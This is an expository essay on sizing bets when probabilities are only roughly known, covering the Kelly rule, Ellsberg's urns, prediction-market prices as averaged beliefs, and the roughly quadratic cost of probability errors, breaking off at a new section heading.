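# Sizing Bets When Probabilities Are Only Roughly Known

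## Contracts, edges and probabilities known only roughly

Decision theory studies how an agent should act when the result depends on events it cannot foresee. The textbook method is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products for each action, and pick the action with the highest total. This works if the agent knows the probabilities, as a casino does, but a voter, an investor or a doctor facing a rare disease usually has only a guess. One branch of the subject covers how to act on such guesses, in particular how much to risk.

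*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) treats such decisions as bets. If one can put the good and bad results of a decision on a single scale, then acting means staking something on an event. The philosopher Frank Ramsey made this point in the 1920s. According to *The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000), he thought that anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

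### Contract, price and edge

Bookmakers quote odds, but the arithmetic is easier with the contracts traded in prediction markets. A contract on an event pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A bettor who stakes 7 dollars on a horse at odds of 4 to 1 against receives 35 dollars if the horse wins (28 dollars in winnings plus the 7-dollar stake) and nothing if it loses. Thirty-five contracts on the horse would pay the same amounts, so the bettor has in effect bought 35 contracts at 0.20 dollars each. In general, odds of k to 1 against correspond to a price of 1/(k + 1) dollars per contract.

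The price, r, can also be read as a probability. If a contract costs 20 cents and horses like this one win one race in five, the contract pays 20 cents on average, so neither side profits in the long run. Gamblers therefore call 0.20 the probability implied by the odds. One can also sell a contract, collecting r now and owing 1 dollar if the event happens. This is equivalent to buying a contract against the event at 1 − r. Real bookmakers sell at a higher price than they buy, for example 0.64 and 0.60, but the simplest models omit this gap.

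Suppose the bettor estimates the horse's chance at 0.26. Each contract is then worth 26 cents to her and costs 20. The difference of 0.06 is her edge, and on 35 contracts she expects a profit of 2.10 dollars. A negative edge is a reason to sell. Aldous and Bruss assume that the number of contracts she trades is proportional to the edge, a rule discussed in the next section. But the edge depends on her estimate. If the horse's chance is really 0.17, she loses 1.05 dollars on average on the same 35 contracts.

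### The true probability and the perceived one

Every bet in this framework therefore involves the price r, the agent's perceived probability p̂ and the true probability p. Aldous and Bruss settled on "perceived" as a compromise, since "estimated" suggests an explicit method and "subjective" a mere opinion. They connect the two probabilities by

p̂ = p + ξ,

where ξ is a random error. Usually they assume that ξ averages zero, so that the agent has no lean in either direction. The RMS error σ, the square root of the average of ξ², then measures how far off the agent typically is. They also keep to events whose probability is not close to 0 or 1. Squared error is a poor yardstick for rare disasters, where a slip from 0.001 to 0.01 can matter more than one from 0.40 to 0.50.

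No agent observes ξ, but a careful agent can check its calibration, which means checking whether events it gave about 20 percent happen about 20 percent of the time. If only 15 percent of them do, it can answer 15 the next time it is inclined to answer 20. Being calibrated differs slightly from having errors that average zero. Calibration concerns the average true probability of events that received the same estimate, while the zero-average assumption concerns the average estimate for events with the same true probability. The two nearly coincide when errors are small.

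### Whether a unique event has a true probability

An election happens only once. Aldous and Bruss themselves describe the sceptical view that either there is no true probability that a politician wins next year, or there is one but nobody can ever tell whether a guess of 60 percent was better than a guess of 40 percent.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, goes further, arguing that in most cases there is no underlying probability to estimate. A forecaster can check a predicted temperature against a thermometer, but no instrument measures the probability of rain. One could define that probability as the share of rainy days if the same situation were repeated endlessly, but nobody can repeat it. One could also define it as a propensity, an underlying tendency of the situation to produce rain, but Spiegelhalter considers this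 practically unverifiable. He makes exceptions for dice, roulette wheels, gas molecules, the inheritance of genes and perhaps quantum events, but not for sport, economics or the weather.

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who shaped Spiegelhalter's view, wrote more bluntly in a 1974 preface that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", and he classed belief in it with belief in phlogiston and witches. Bayesian Spectacles reprints the preface in *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*. Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti rejected the idea that a person's probabilities are guesses at objective ones. If he was right, there is no objective probability from which to measure the error ξ.

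De Finetti also showed why someone who does not believe in chances can still calculate with p. A series of events is exchangeable for a person if the probability she gives to any run of successes and failures does not depend on their order. De Finetti proved that she must then act as if the events were independent, all with the same unknown chance of success, and as if she had a probability distribution over that chance. The theorem applies only to a series of events, which a regular at the racetrack may have. Someone betting on a single referendum has to decide which other events count as similar, and that decision is as much a judgment as the probability was.

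A second reply comes from prediction tournaments, in which contestants put probabilities on questions such as whether Benjamin Netanyahu will cease to be prime minister before a given date. The usual penalty is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If the true probability is p, a contestant who states p̂ has an expected score of

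p(1 − p̂)² + (1 − p)p̂² = p(1 − p) + (p̂ − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the same for everyone who answers the question, so subtracting one contestant's average score from another's cancels it. Apart from luck, the result is the difference between their squared RMS errors. One can therefore learn who estimates better without knowing the true probabilities. Luck still has a large effect. Aldous and Bruss report that over 100 questions, under fairly plausible assumptions, a contestant with an RMS error of 0.15 beats one with 0.20 only about 75 percent of the time. Finding the absolute size of either error is much harder.

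This algebra assumes the p in dispute, as a follower of de Finetti will object. The scores do not assume it, so even the sceptic has to accept a gap in scores that persists over hundreds of questions. The sceptic is right about a single election taken alone.

### Ellsberg's urns

Some probability estimates are firmer than others. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the chances can be measured, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Critics doubted that the difference mattered to behaviour. Ramsey, and later the statistician Leonard Savage, proposed asking a person which of two events she would rather stake the same prize on. If her answers obey certain axioms, an observer can work out her probabilities from them, however little she knows about the events, and all uncertainty can be treated as risk.

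In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg applied this test to cases where he expected it to fail. He described two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The first holds them in a proportion unknown to you, and the second holds exactly 50 of each. You win 100 dollars if you draw the colour you bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within an urn, yet preferred the second urn whether they were betting on red or on black. By this test, their preferences mean that red and black in the first urn each have a probability below one half. But a ball from that urn must be either red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are below one half.

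His other example uses a single urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Write r, b and y for the probabilities of the three colours (in this example only, r is not a price). The first choice requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both, and changing the size of the prize does not remove the contradiction, because the prize multiplies both sides of each inequality equally.

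Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a variant that rules out a tie as the reason for choosing red. In the original problem, an agent who splits the 60 unknown balls evenly gives red and black a probability of one third each. The variant has 30 red marbles and 70 that are yellow or blue, so an even split makes yellow worth 0.35 and red only 0.30. Bradley reports that many people still choose red.

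Ellsberg's own evidence was informal, a large number of answers he had collected outside any experiment, but an almost identical experiment that the economist John Chipman had run independently supported it. Ellsberg was impressed that thoughtful people stood by their choices after he showed them that those choices conflicted with the axioms. Savage was among them when Ellsberg last tested him, though the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Fear of the worst payoff alone does not explain the choices that broke the axioms, since every one of the bets can pay nothing. Ellsberg concluded that people respond to the ambiguity of their information, which depends on how much of it there is, how reliable it is and how consistent it is. When he supposed that people had first drawn a small sample of two red balls and two black from the unknown urn, their reluctance to bet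 on it shrank but did not vanish.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein trace the choices of Ellsberg's subjects to habits of suspicion from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet probably knows something the other person doesn't. An agent with precise probabilities, including one for the chance that the urn is rigged, could then make the same choices.

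### Sets of probabilities

A set of probability distributions may fit the choices even if no single distribution does. A credal set contains every probability distribution that the agent does not rule out. For the three-colour urn, it contains all the distributions that give red a probability of 1/3, black λ, and yellow 2/3 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 2/3. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.

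| Bet wins on | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent who ranks the bets by their lower probabilities prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which is Ellsberg's pattern. Other rules for choosing with a credal set give other answers, so the set alone does not determine which bet to choose. Black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but whenever one is high the other is low. The full set includes this link, while the lower and upper probabilities omit it.

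The RMS error σ measures, from the outside, how far an agent's single best estimate tends to miss. A credal set instead represents the agent's own uncertainty, and it need not single out a best estimate or attach weights to its members.

De Finetti was unimpressed by such sets. He and Savage compared an interval of probabilities to the area of a triangle when only its longest and shortest sides are known. According to the summary by Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, they argued that we can then only bound the area, but the triangle still has a definite one, and a person who has thought hard enough likewise has a definite probability. Ellsberg's cases count against this as a description of people. If his subjects had a precise probability that they had merely failed to pin down, their choices would be consistent with it, but no single probability fits their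 choices.

### Probability as a betting rate

De Finetti treated a probability as a betting rate rather than a feature of the world. In Gillies's version, an agent names a number q for an event, and an opponent then chooses a stake S, which can be positive or negative. The agent pays qS and receives S if the event happens. The agent is therefore buying S contracts at price q if S is positive, and selling contracts at that price if S is negative. The agent's degree of belief in the event is measured by q.

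The agent must not know in advance which side of the bet it will be on. A share dealer will quote a low price to a customer who is known to be selling and a high price to one who is known to be buying. Only a dealer who doesn't know which the customer wants to do has to quote what the share seems worth. The stake must also be small compared with the agent's wealth. Nobody with savings of 500 pounds should bet it all on tomorrow's rain, and a rate quoted for such a bet would reflect fear of ruin as well as belief. But the stake should not be too small either because, as Ramsey noticed, people do not bother about trifles. Gillies thinks one can usually find a level in between.

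The laws of probability follow from this set-up. Suppose an agent quotes 0.60 that a candidate wins and 0.50 that the candidate does not. The opponent sells the agent one contract on each, so the agent pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whoever wins. A combination of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that an agent avoids every Dutch book if and only if its rates obey the axioms of probability.

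De Finetti later lost confidence in the method. He worried that people do not value money in proportion to its amount, and that an agent betting against an opponent may gain by misstating its rate. He eventually preferred to elicit probabilities with a Brier-type penalty, which needs no opponent. Berkovitz infers from these worries that de Finetti meant betting to measure belief, not to define it, since betting rates could not misrepresent belief if they defined it.

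Another way to loosen the scheme is to let the agent name two prices. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* describes an agent who will buy a contract at 0.30 or less, sell it at 0.70 or more, and need not trade in between. Bradley adds that an agent may refuse to bet on an event without wanting to bet against it, because the agent may lack evidence either way.

De Finetti's agent sets the price, and somebody else sets the quantity. The agent must accept any number of contracts, within reason, at that price, so the size of the bet carries no information about its belief. Nau's *Indeterminate Probabilities on Finite Sets* later relaxed this condition by letting the agent limit the stakes. At the racetrack, the market sets the price at 0.20, and a bettor who believes the probability is 0.26 decides how many contracts to buy. Her edge is 6 cents on every contract, so if she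 cared only about expected profit, she would bet everything she owns. She would bet less only for some other reason, such as the harm a large loss would do her or doubt about the 0.26.

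## Betting in proportion to the perceived edge

A bettor who thinks a 20-cent contract is worth 26 cents still has to decide how many to buy. Aldous and Bruss base their answer on two assumptions. The first is that an agent takes whatever action would be best if p̂ were the true probability. In one of their examples, a couple planning a wedding months ahead would prefer an outdoor venue if the day is dry and an indoor one if it is wet. Suppose an outdoor wedding is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet day, while an indoor wedding is worth 7 on a dry day and 6 on a wet day. The venues are then equally good if the probability of rain is 1/3. A couple who guess more than 1/3 book the indoor venue, whether the guess comes from a century of weather records or from a hunch.

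The second assumption sets the size of a bet. The agent buys

κ(p̂ − r)

contracts, or sells if the number is negative. The constant κ reflects the agent's budget. A bettor who buys 35 contracts on an edge of 0.06 would buy 70 on an edge of 0.12, and none at all if the price rose to meet her estimate. Aldous and Bruss chose this proportional rule as the simplest way to express the intuition that a larger edge deserves a larger bet. They add that it is roughly the Kelly rule, which gives it a firmer basis than intuition.

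### The Kelly rule

Suppose a bettor with 1,000 dollars can buy contracts at 0.40 and believes the probability is 0.50. Staking everything would get her 2,500 contracts and an expected gain of 250 dollars, but she would lose all her money half the time. If she kept betting this way, her chance of having anything left after ten bets would be 1 in 1,024. She could instead stake the same small sum every time, but then her bets would not grow with her wealth.

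In a 1956 paper in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, John Kelly proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. A gambler who stakes a fraction of her money multiplies her wealth by one factor when she wins and by another when she loses. Over a long series of bets, her wealth's growth depends on the average logarithm of those factors. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) cites the classical result that, in the limit of many bets, a Kelly bettor will with probability 1 end up richer than an otherwise identical bettor who uses another rule.

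The size of the bet follows from a short calculation. A bettor with wealth W who buys x contracts at price r ends with W + (1 − r)x if the event happens and W − rx if it does not. She chooses x to maximize

p̂ ln(W + (1 − r)x) + (1 − p̂) ln(W − rx).

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

p̂(1 − r)/(W + (1 − r)x) = (1 − p̂)r/(W − rx).

Cross-multiplying and collecting the terms in x gives

x = W(p̂ − r)/(r(1 − r)).

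The x contracts cost rx dollars, or a fraction (p̂ − r)/(1 − r) of her wealth. With 1,000 dollars, a price of 0.40 and an estimate of 0.50, she stakes one sixth of her wealth, about 167 dollars, and gets 417 contracts. She ends with 1,250 dollars if the event happens and 833 if it does not. By her estimate, her expected profit is only 42 dollars, but she can never go broke. In general, a Kelly bettor's wealth changes by a factor of p̂/r if the event happens and (1 − p̂)/(1 − r) if it does not. When the edge is negative, the formula for x gives the number of contracts to sell.

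Long (2026), in *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions*, derives the formula almost without calculus by treating cash as a bet on every outcome. Suppose the bettor splits her 1,000 dollars according to her own probabilities, with 500 on the event and 500 against it. The first 500 buys 1,250 contracts on the event at 0.40, and the second buys 833 contracts against it at 0.60. One contract of each kind pays 1 dollar whatever happens, so 833 pairs are equivalent to 833 dollars in cash. That leaves a bet of 417 contracts on the event, as before. Kelly's original paper contains this version of the rule, in which a bettor facing fair odds divides her money in proportion to her probabilities and ignores the odds.

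At a fixed price, the Kelly rule is exactly the proportional rule with κ = W/(r(1 − r)), but this κ varies with the price. It is 4 times the bettor's wealth at a price of 0.50, 4.8 times at 0.30 or 0.70, 11 times at 0.10, and 101 times at 0.01. A constant κ is therefore a fair approximation for events of middling probability and a bad one for long shots, which is one reason Aldous and Bruss leave out extreme probabilities. Their κ also stays the same after a win or a loss, while a Kelly bettor recalculates hers from her new wealth.

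The formula assumes a single bet. A bettor with several open bets has to consider every combination of results, and ten independent bets have 1,024. In *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, Tepelyan and Lam (2026) explain that this problem generally has no closed-form solution and that listing every combination becomes impractical beyond about 24 bets. They add that the Kelly rule does not suit every investor, even in the long run. Someone who minds losses more than logarithmic utility implies should bet less than the formula prescribes, even if she is certain of her probability.

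### Why only the mean of the belief matters

It may seem reckless to put a rough guess into a formula derived for known probabilities. But there is a good argument for doing exactly that. Once the bettor has chosen x, her two possible final fortunes, A and B, are fixed. For any given true probability p, her expected log wealth is

p ln A + (1 − p) ln B,

which is linear in p. If she is unsure of p, she averages this expression over her belief about p, and the average of a linear expression depends only on the mean. Writing m for the mean of her belief, she gets m ln A + (1 − m) ln B. The spread of her belief has dropped out.

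At a price of 0.40 and with 1,000 dollars each, a bettor who is certain that the probability is 0.50 and another who considers 0.30 and 0.70 equally likely should both stake 167 dollars. The second bettor's bet is bad if the probability is 0.30 and very good if it is 0.70, but given what she knows, her chance of winning is also 0.50.

For a single bet, this doesn't depend on the logarithm, because any other measure of how much she values her final wealth could replace ln in the expression and the result would still be linear in p. The argument therefore applies to Ellsberg's two urns. Someone who thinks every mixture of red and black balls is equally likely has a mean of one half for red, and should be as willing to bet on the unknown urn as on the one with 50 of each. Ellsberg's subjects can reject this conclusion only if they deny having a probability distribution over the mixtures or refuse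 to average over it.

Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, worked out the best policy for a gambler who faces repeated bets with the same unknown chance of success and updates her belief after each result. To maximize expected log wealth, she should stake at every step a fraction that is a linear function of her current mean estimate of that chance. She needs no further correction for the spread of her belief, even though a less certain bettor has more to learn.

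Suppose two gamblers can bet on an event at a price of 0.50, and both have a mean estimate of 0.60 for its probability. One is about as confident as if she had seen 6 successes in 10 trials, the other as if she had seen 60 in 100. Both stake 20 percent of their wealth. If the event doesn't happen, the first gambler's mean drops to 6/11, or 0.545, and her next stake is 9 percent. The second gambler's mean drops to 60/101, or 0.594, and she stakes 19 percent. The spread of their beliefs affects how quickly they change their bets, but each bet depends only on the mean at the time.

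The gambler can choose each stake without considering later bets, for two reasons. The logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term for each bet, so the stake on one bet does not change how much later bets can add to it. She also sees each result however much she stakes, so she has no reason to bet more in order to learn, as she would if she could see results only by betting.

The argument is sound, but it applies to the mean of the forecaster's belief, and p̂ may not be that mean. A forecaster whose record shows poor calibration should correct her estimate before she puts it into the formula. She should also adjust it if the person on the other side of the bet probably knows more than she does. The argument doesn't justify betting at full size on an estimate that lacks these corrections. Aldous and Bruss use the term "allowance issue" for the question of whether agents should allow for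 their own likely error. They leave it mostly open, though in preliminary work on the Kelly rule they found it hard to do better than taking p̂ at face value.

### The market price as an average belief

So far the price has been given, but if everyone in a market bets in proportion to their edge, their bets determine the price. Aldous and Bruss describe two friends who estimate an event's probability at 20 and 30 percent and bet at a price of 0.25. If they have the same κ, one wants to buy exactly as many contracts as the other wants to sell. For any number of bettors, purchases and sales balance when the sum of κ(p̂ − r) over all of them is zero, so the price is the average of their estimates, weighted by κ.

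For Kelly bettors κ is wealth divided by r(1 − r), and they all face the same r. The weights are therefore simply their wealth, as Beygelzimer and colleagues prove. Suppose one bettor has 1,000 dollars and believes the probability is 0.60, and another has 3,000 dollars and believes it is 0.50. The price is

(1,000 × 0.60 + 3,000 × 0.50)/4,000 = 0.525.

At that price, the first bettor wants to buy about 301 contracts and the second wants to sell about 301. If the event happens, the first ends with $1,143 and the second with $2,857. If it does not, the first ends with $842 and the second with $3,158.

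These sums are also what Bayes' theorem gives. Read the bettors' initial shares of the money, 1/4 and 3/4, as the probabilities that each of them has the right forecast. After the event happens, the theorem raises the first probability to

0.25 × 0.60/0.525 = 0.286,

and 28.6 percent of 4,000 dollars is 1,143 dollars. In the next round, on an event of the same kind, the price would be 0.529. The market has learned something although neither bettor has changed her mind.

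Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 bettors who began with equal wealth and fixed beliefs scattered at random between 0 and 1. They bet for 150 rounds on an event with a true probability of 0.50 in each round. The price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened so far. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and bettors with beliefs near 2/3 then held most of the money.

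They also prove a guarantee that doesn't assume a true probability exists, so a follower of de Finetti could accept it. It uses the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by −ln of the probability she gave to what happened. Over any series of events, the market's total penalty exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/s), where s is that trader's starting share of the money. With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is 4.6. A forecaster who always says 0.50 accumulates a penalty that large in seven events, so over hundreds of events the market does almost as well as its best trader. The limit holds because a trader who outscored the market by more would end up with more money than the whole market contains.

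People also change their minds while their bets are still open. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, gives the example of Bob and Alice, who have 50 dollars each and bet on a basketball game. Bob gives the home team an 80 percent chance of winning and Alice gives it 50 percent, so the price is 0.65, and Bob buys 33 contracts for 21.43 dollars. After the first quarter, Bob lowers his estimate to 50 percent. The price falls to 0.50 because they now agree, and each of Bob's contracts loses 15 cents. Bob's wealth is now 45 dollars and Alice's is 55. The price remains a wealth-weighted average in later rounds, as long as each bettor's wealth includes both cash and existing contracts, valued at the current price.

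### When the price is not the average

The economist Charles Manski questioned whether traders' beliefs can be inferred precisely from a market price. He considered traders who care only about expected profit and so stake everything they have. At a price of one third, a buyer with 100 dollars can afford 300 contracts, while a seller, who risks two thirds of a dollar on each, can cover only 150. With equal wealth, the market therefore needs two sellers for every buyer. This means that a third of the traders think the event's probability is above one third and the rest think it is below, so their average belief could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.56.

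In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) reply that Manski's traders are an extreme case. If traders have logarithmic utility, the price equals the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, which is the simple average when rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs. For other common degrees of risk aversion, the number of contracts a trader wants is still nearly proportional to her edge when her belief is within 10 to 20 percentage points of the price. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a range of ten points, the price was usually within one point of the mean belief. The gap widens as traders disagree more, and it is largest at prices near 0 and 1.

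They also used real data from the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents and polls found that 62 percent of the public thought he was more likely to win. They fitted several distributions of belief to these two numbers, and each had a mean close to 0.55. This is limited support, because the theory predicts the least distortion at prices near one half, and they had to assume that traders thought like the people polled.

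Traders who are less cautious than Kelly bettors pull the price towards one half, which makes long shots too expensive. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that real markets do overprice long shots, particularly when the result is far in the future. Less cautious betting may explain this pattern, but so could a taste for long shots among gamblers.

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) use the proportional rule as a benchmark to study betting on the 2024 presidential election on Kalshi, an American exchange. Users who traded only once put 73 percent of their money on Kamala Harris, but users with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and the price favoured Donald Trump. Another exchange, PredictIt, caps each trader's investment at 850 dollars per contract, so rich traders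 cannot influence the price much more than others. The price of a Trump victory averaged 0.53 there over the last month, against 0.57 to 0.60 on exchanges without such a cap. These results are what one would expect if money sets the price. They do not test the proportional rule itself, because Crane and Strumpf could see what people bought but not what they believed.

A large market is not necessarily accurate. If the traders with most of the money share an error, adding more traders like them moves the price closer to the wrong number. The Bayesian shift of wealth should eventually correct this, but only if the same traders keep betting. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models a market in which newcomers with random beliefs keep replacing established traders. Lucky bold bets make a few people very rich, and the price follows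 their opinions without ever settling on the true probability. However, the model defines the true probability as the plain average of everyone's beliefs, whereas a horse's chances of winning a race do not depend on what the crowd thinks.

Some people also trade for reasons other than an edge. On PredictIt in 2016, donors to Hillary Clinton's campaign bought Trump contracts more heavily than comparable traders did. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as insurance against a result the donors feared. Someone who applied the proportional rule in reverse to infer the donors' beliefs from their purchases would conclude that they expected Trump to win.

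The market model is also in tension with the argument for using the mean. Bettors in the model take the price as given and learn nothing from it. But the price is an average of other people's beliefs, so a bettor who uses all her information should let it influence her estimate. If all traders were fully rational and started from the same prior, the no-trade theorems of economics imply that nobody would bet, because each would think the price reflects at least as much information as she has. People do trade, so they evidently trust their own judgment more than such traders would. A bettor who only partly trusts her own judgment ends up with a mean between her first estimate and the price, so she bets less.

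## What an error in the probability costs

A bettor who applies the proportional rule to a wrong estimate buys the wrong number of contracts, but a small error causes little loss. In most decisions the loss grows with the square of the error, so an estimate that is off by 0.10 causes four times the loss of one that is off by 0.05. Aldous and Bruss call this the error-squared principle.

### Why the cost grows with the square

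Suppose a farmer divides a field between a crop that needs a wet summer and one that needs a dry summer. If she gives a share x of the field to the wet-weather crop, she falls short of the best possible income by 10,000x² dollars in a dry summer and by 10,000(1 − x)² dollars in a wet one. Her expected shortfall is smallest when x equals the probability of a wet summer. If that probability is 0.40, she should plant 40 percent of the field with the wet-weather crop, and her expected shortfall is 2,400 dollars. If she believes it is 0.50 and plants half, the expected shortfall rises to 2,500 dollars, so her error costs her 100 dollars. The error would cost her 400 dollars if she believed the probability was 0.60, and 25 dollars if she believed it was 0.45.

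The same thing happens whenever the payoff is a smooth function of the action. At the best action the payoff curve is flat, because otherwise a small change would improve it. Moving a small distance h away from the best action therefore loses about ch²/2, where c measures how sharply the curve bends. The chosen action usually shifts in proportion to the estimate, so h is about m(p̂ − p) for some constant m. Putting the two together, the cost is about

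(cm²/2)(p̂ − p)².

Over many similar decisions, the average cost is a constant times σ², the square of the RMS error. The direction of the errors doesn't matter, so a farmer whose estimates are always 0.10 too high loses as much as one whose estimates are randomly 0.10 too high or too low.

### Choosing one of two venues

The couple from the previous section must choose either an indoor or an outdoor venue, so their payoff is not smooth in this sense. By their valuations, an outdoor wedding is worth 10(1 − p) on average and an indoor one 7 − p, where p is the probability of rain. The outdoor value minus the indoor value is 3 − 9p, which is zero at the critical value of 1/3. If their estimate falls on the same side of 1/3 as the true probability, they book the right venue and lose nothing from the error. If it falls on the other side, they lose 9|p − 1/3| on average.

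The loss grows with the square of the error only when averaged over many couples. For a single couple, it depends on whether the error leads them to book the wrong venue. If the true probability is 0.40, they lose 0.6 with an estimate of either 0.30 or 0.10, and nothing with an estimate of 0.90. Now suppose the couples' true probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and every estimate is 0.10 too high. One couple in ten then books the wrong venue, and those couples lose 0.45 on average, so the average loss over all couples is 0.045. If the estimates are 0.20 too high, twice as many couples choose wrongly and they lose twice as much on average, so the average loss over all couples is four times as large, at 0.18.

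This requires that true probabilities not be concentrated near the critical value. *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (2017) states the condition as a bound on the density of cases near that value, and shows that the loss shrinks even faster than the square of the error if hardly any cases lie there. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) examines the same kind of choice between two treatments, but judges a prediction by the largest average loss that any possible state of the world could produce. For the couple, this worst-case loss is nearly 0.9 for an error of 0.10 and nearly 1.8 for an error of 0.20, so it grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square.

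People who use the same forecast also have different critical values. One person takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 10 percent, another only when it is 60. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, consider users who lose c if they prepare for an event that does not happen and 1 − c if they fail to prepare for one that does. Such a user should prepare when the probability is above c. If the values of c are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the users' average loss is (1 − p̂)²/2 when the event happens and p̂²/2 when it does not. That is half the forecaster's Brier score. (Flores and colleagues leave out the half in their theorem.)

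Since the Brier score averages over all these users, a forecaster can improve it and still do worse for some of them. *Probability Contracts* (2026) includes an example in which language models gave two probabilities for the same event. Averaging the two always improves the expected Brier score compared with picking one at random. But in 3 of 20 combinations of model and critical value, decisions based on the average cost more.

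Aldous and Bruss also model a buyer choosing among a great many items, such as houses, whose values she misjudges. On average, e^(−x) items are worth more than x, so better items are rarer, and the best is worth 1 more than the second best. The buyer's estimate of each value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and she takes the item that looks best. Aldous and Bruss computed her average loss numerically and describe it as growing with σ² at first and linearly later, but an exact calculation gives σ²/2 for every σ. The errors raise the highest perceived value by σ²/2 on average, but the buyer overestimates the item she chooses by an average of σ², so it is worth σ²/2 less than the best item on average. With σ = 0.5, the loss is 0.125, an eighth of the average gap between the best two.

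Overestimation matters more at an auction, where many people bid what the item seems worth to them. In the same model, the winner on average loses σ² if she pays her own bid and gains 1 − σ² if she pays the second-highest bid.

### A bet between two friends

In all these examples the agent's only opponent is nature, and an error can only hurt. In a bet against another person, the other person's errors count too. Call the two friends from the previous section A and B, with perceived probabilities a and b and the same κ. If a is above b, A buys κ(a − r) contracts from B at the midpoint price, r = (a + b)/2. Each contract earns A p − r on average, so A's mean gain is

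κ(a − r)(p − r) = (κ/4)[(b − p)² − (a − p)²].

A therefore gains on average if her estimate is closer to the truth than B's, and her expected gain is κ/4 times B's squared error minus A's. Over many bets, the gain per bet averages κ/4 times the difference between B's and A's squared RMS errors. Aldous and Bruss derive this average by assuming that neither friend's errors lean in one direction, but the assumption is unnecessary because the first formula holds for each bet. The result also holds if the friends' errors are related, for instance because they read the same newspaper.

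Suppose A's estimate is 0.30, B's is 0.20 and κ is 1,000. A buys 50 contracts at $0.25 each. She wins $37.50 if the event happens and loses $12.50 if it does not. Each friend expects a profit of $2.50, and at least one of them must be wrong. If the true probability is 0.27, A gains $1 on average.

The algebra does not depend on p being a probability, so one can replace p with the outcome, 1 or 0, and the squared errors become Brier scores. If the event happens, B's score is 0.64 and A's is 0.49, so B pays A 250 times the difference of 0.15, or 37.50 dollars. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.04 and 0.09, and A pays B 12.50 dollars. In effect, the friend with the higher Brier score pays the other a quarter of κ times the difference in their scores. This version of the identity does not assume that the event has a true probability, so even a follower of de Finetti can accept it.

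It also answers a question that Aldous and Bruss raise in passing, whether a friend would gain by misstating her probability. If A says 0.26 instead of 0.30, the price falls to 0.23, but she gets only 30 contracts, and by her own estimate her expected profit falls from 2.50 to 2.10 dollars. If she says 0.36, she gets 80 contracts at 0.28, and her expected profit falls to 1.60 dollars. Her report affects her payment only through her own Brier score, and she expects the best score when she reports her true probability.

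The blog post *Even Odds* derives the same bet by looking for a rule under which both sides expect the same profit and neither gains by lying. A reply, *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, points out a loophole. If A says 0.26 and then persuades B to double the bet after both have stated their probabilities, she holds 60 contracts at 0.23 and expects 4.20 dollars. To prevent this, the friends have to fix κ before either names a probability.

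*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) extends the bet to any number of people. Each player names a probability and puts up a wager, and money passes between every pair according to the difference in their Brier scores, scaled by the two wagers. No player can lose more than their wager. On average, money flows from the player whose estimate is further from the truth to the one who is closer. Lambert and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only scheme of its kind that treats players alike, rewards accuracy, depends only on each player's share of the money, and gives no advantage to someone who enters under several names.

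In that scheme, a player who cares only about expected profit should wager as much as she can if she expects to outscore the others, and nothing if she does not. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) instead compare her score with a benchmark that depends only on the other players, and charge her an amount that grows with the square of her wager. If her expected advantage over the benchmark is D and the charge on a wager w is cw², she maximizes wD − cw². Her best wager is D/(2c), which is proportional to her advantage, much as the proportional rule ties a bet to the edge. Luo and colleagues let language models place such wagers and used the wagers as weights when averaging the models' predictions. The results were about as good as those of methods that learn the weights centrally.

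### Finding the best forecaster

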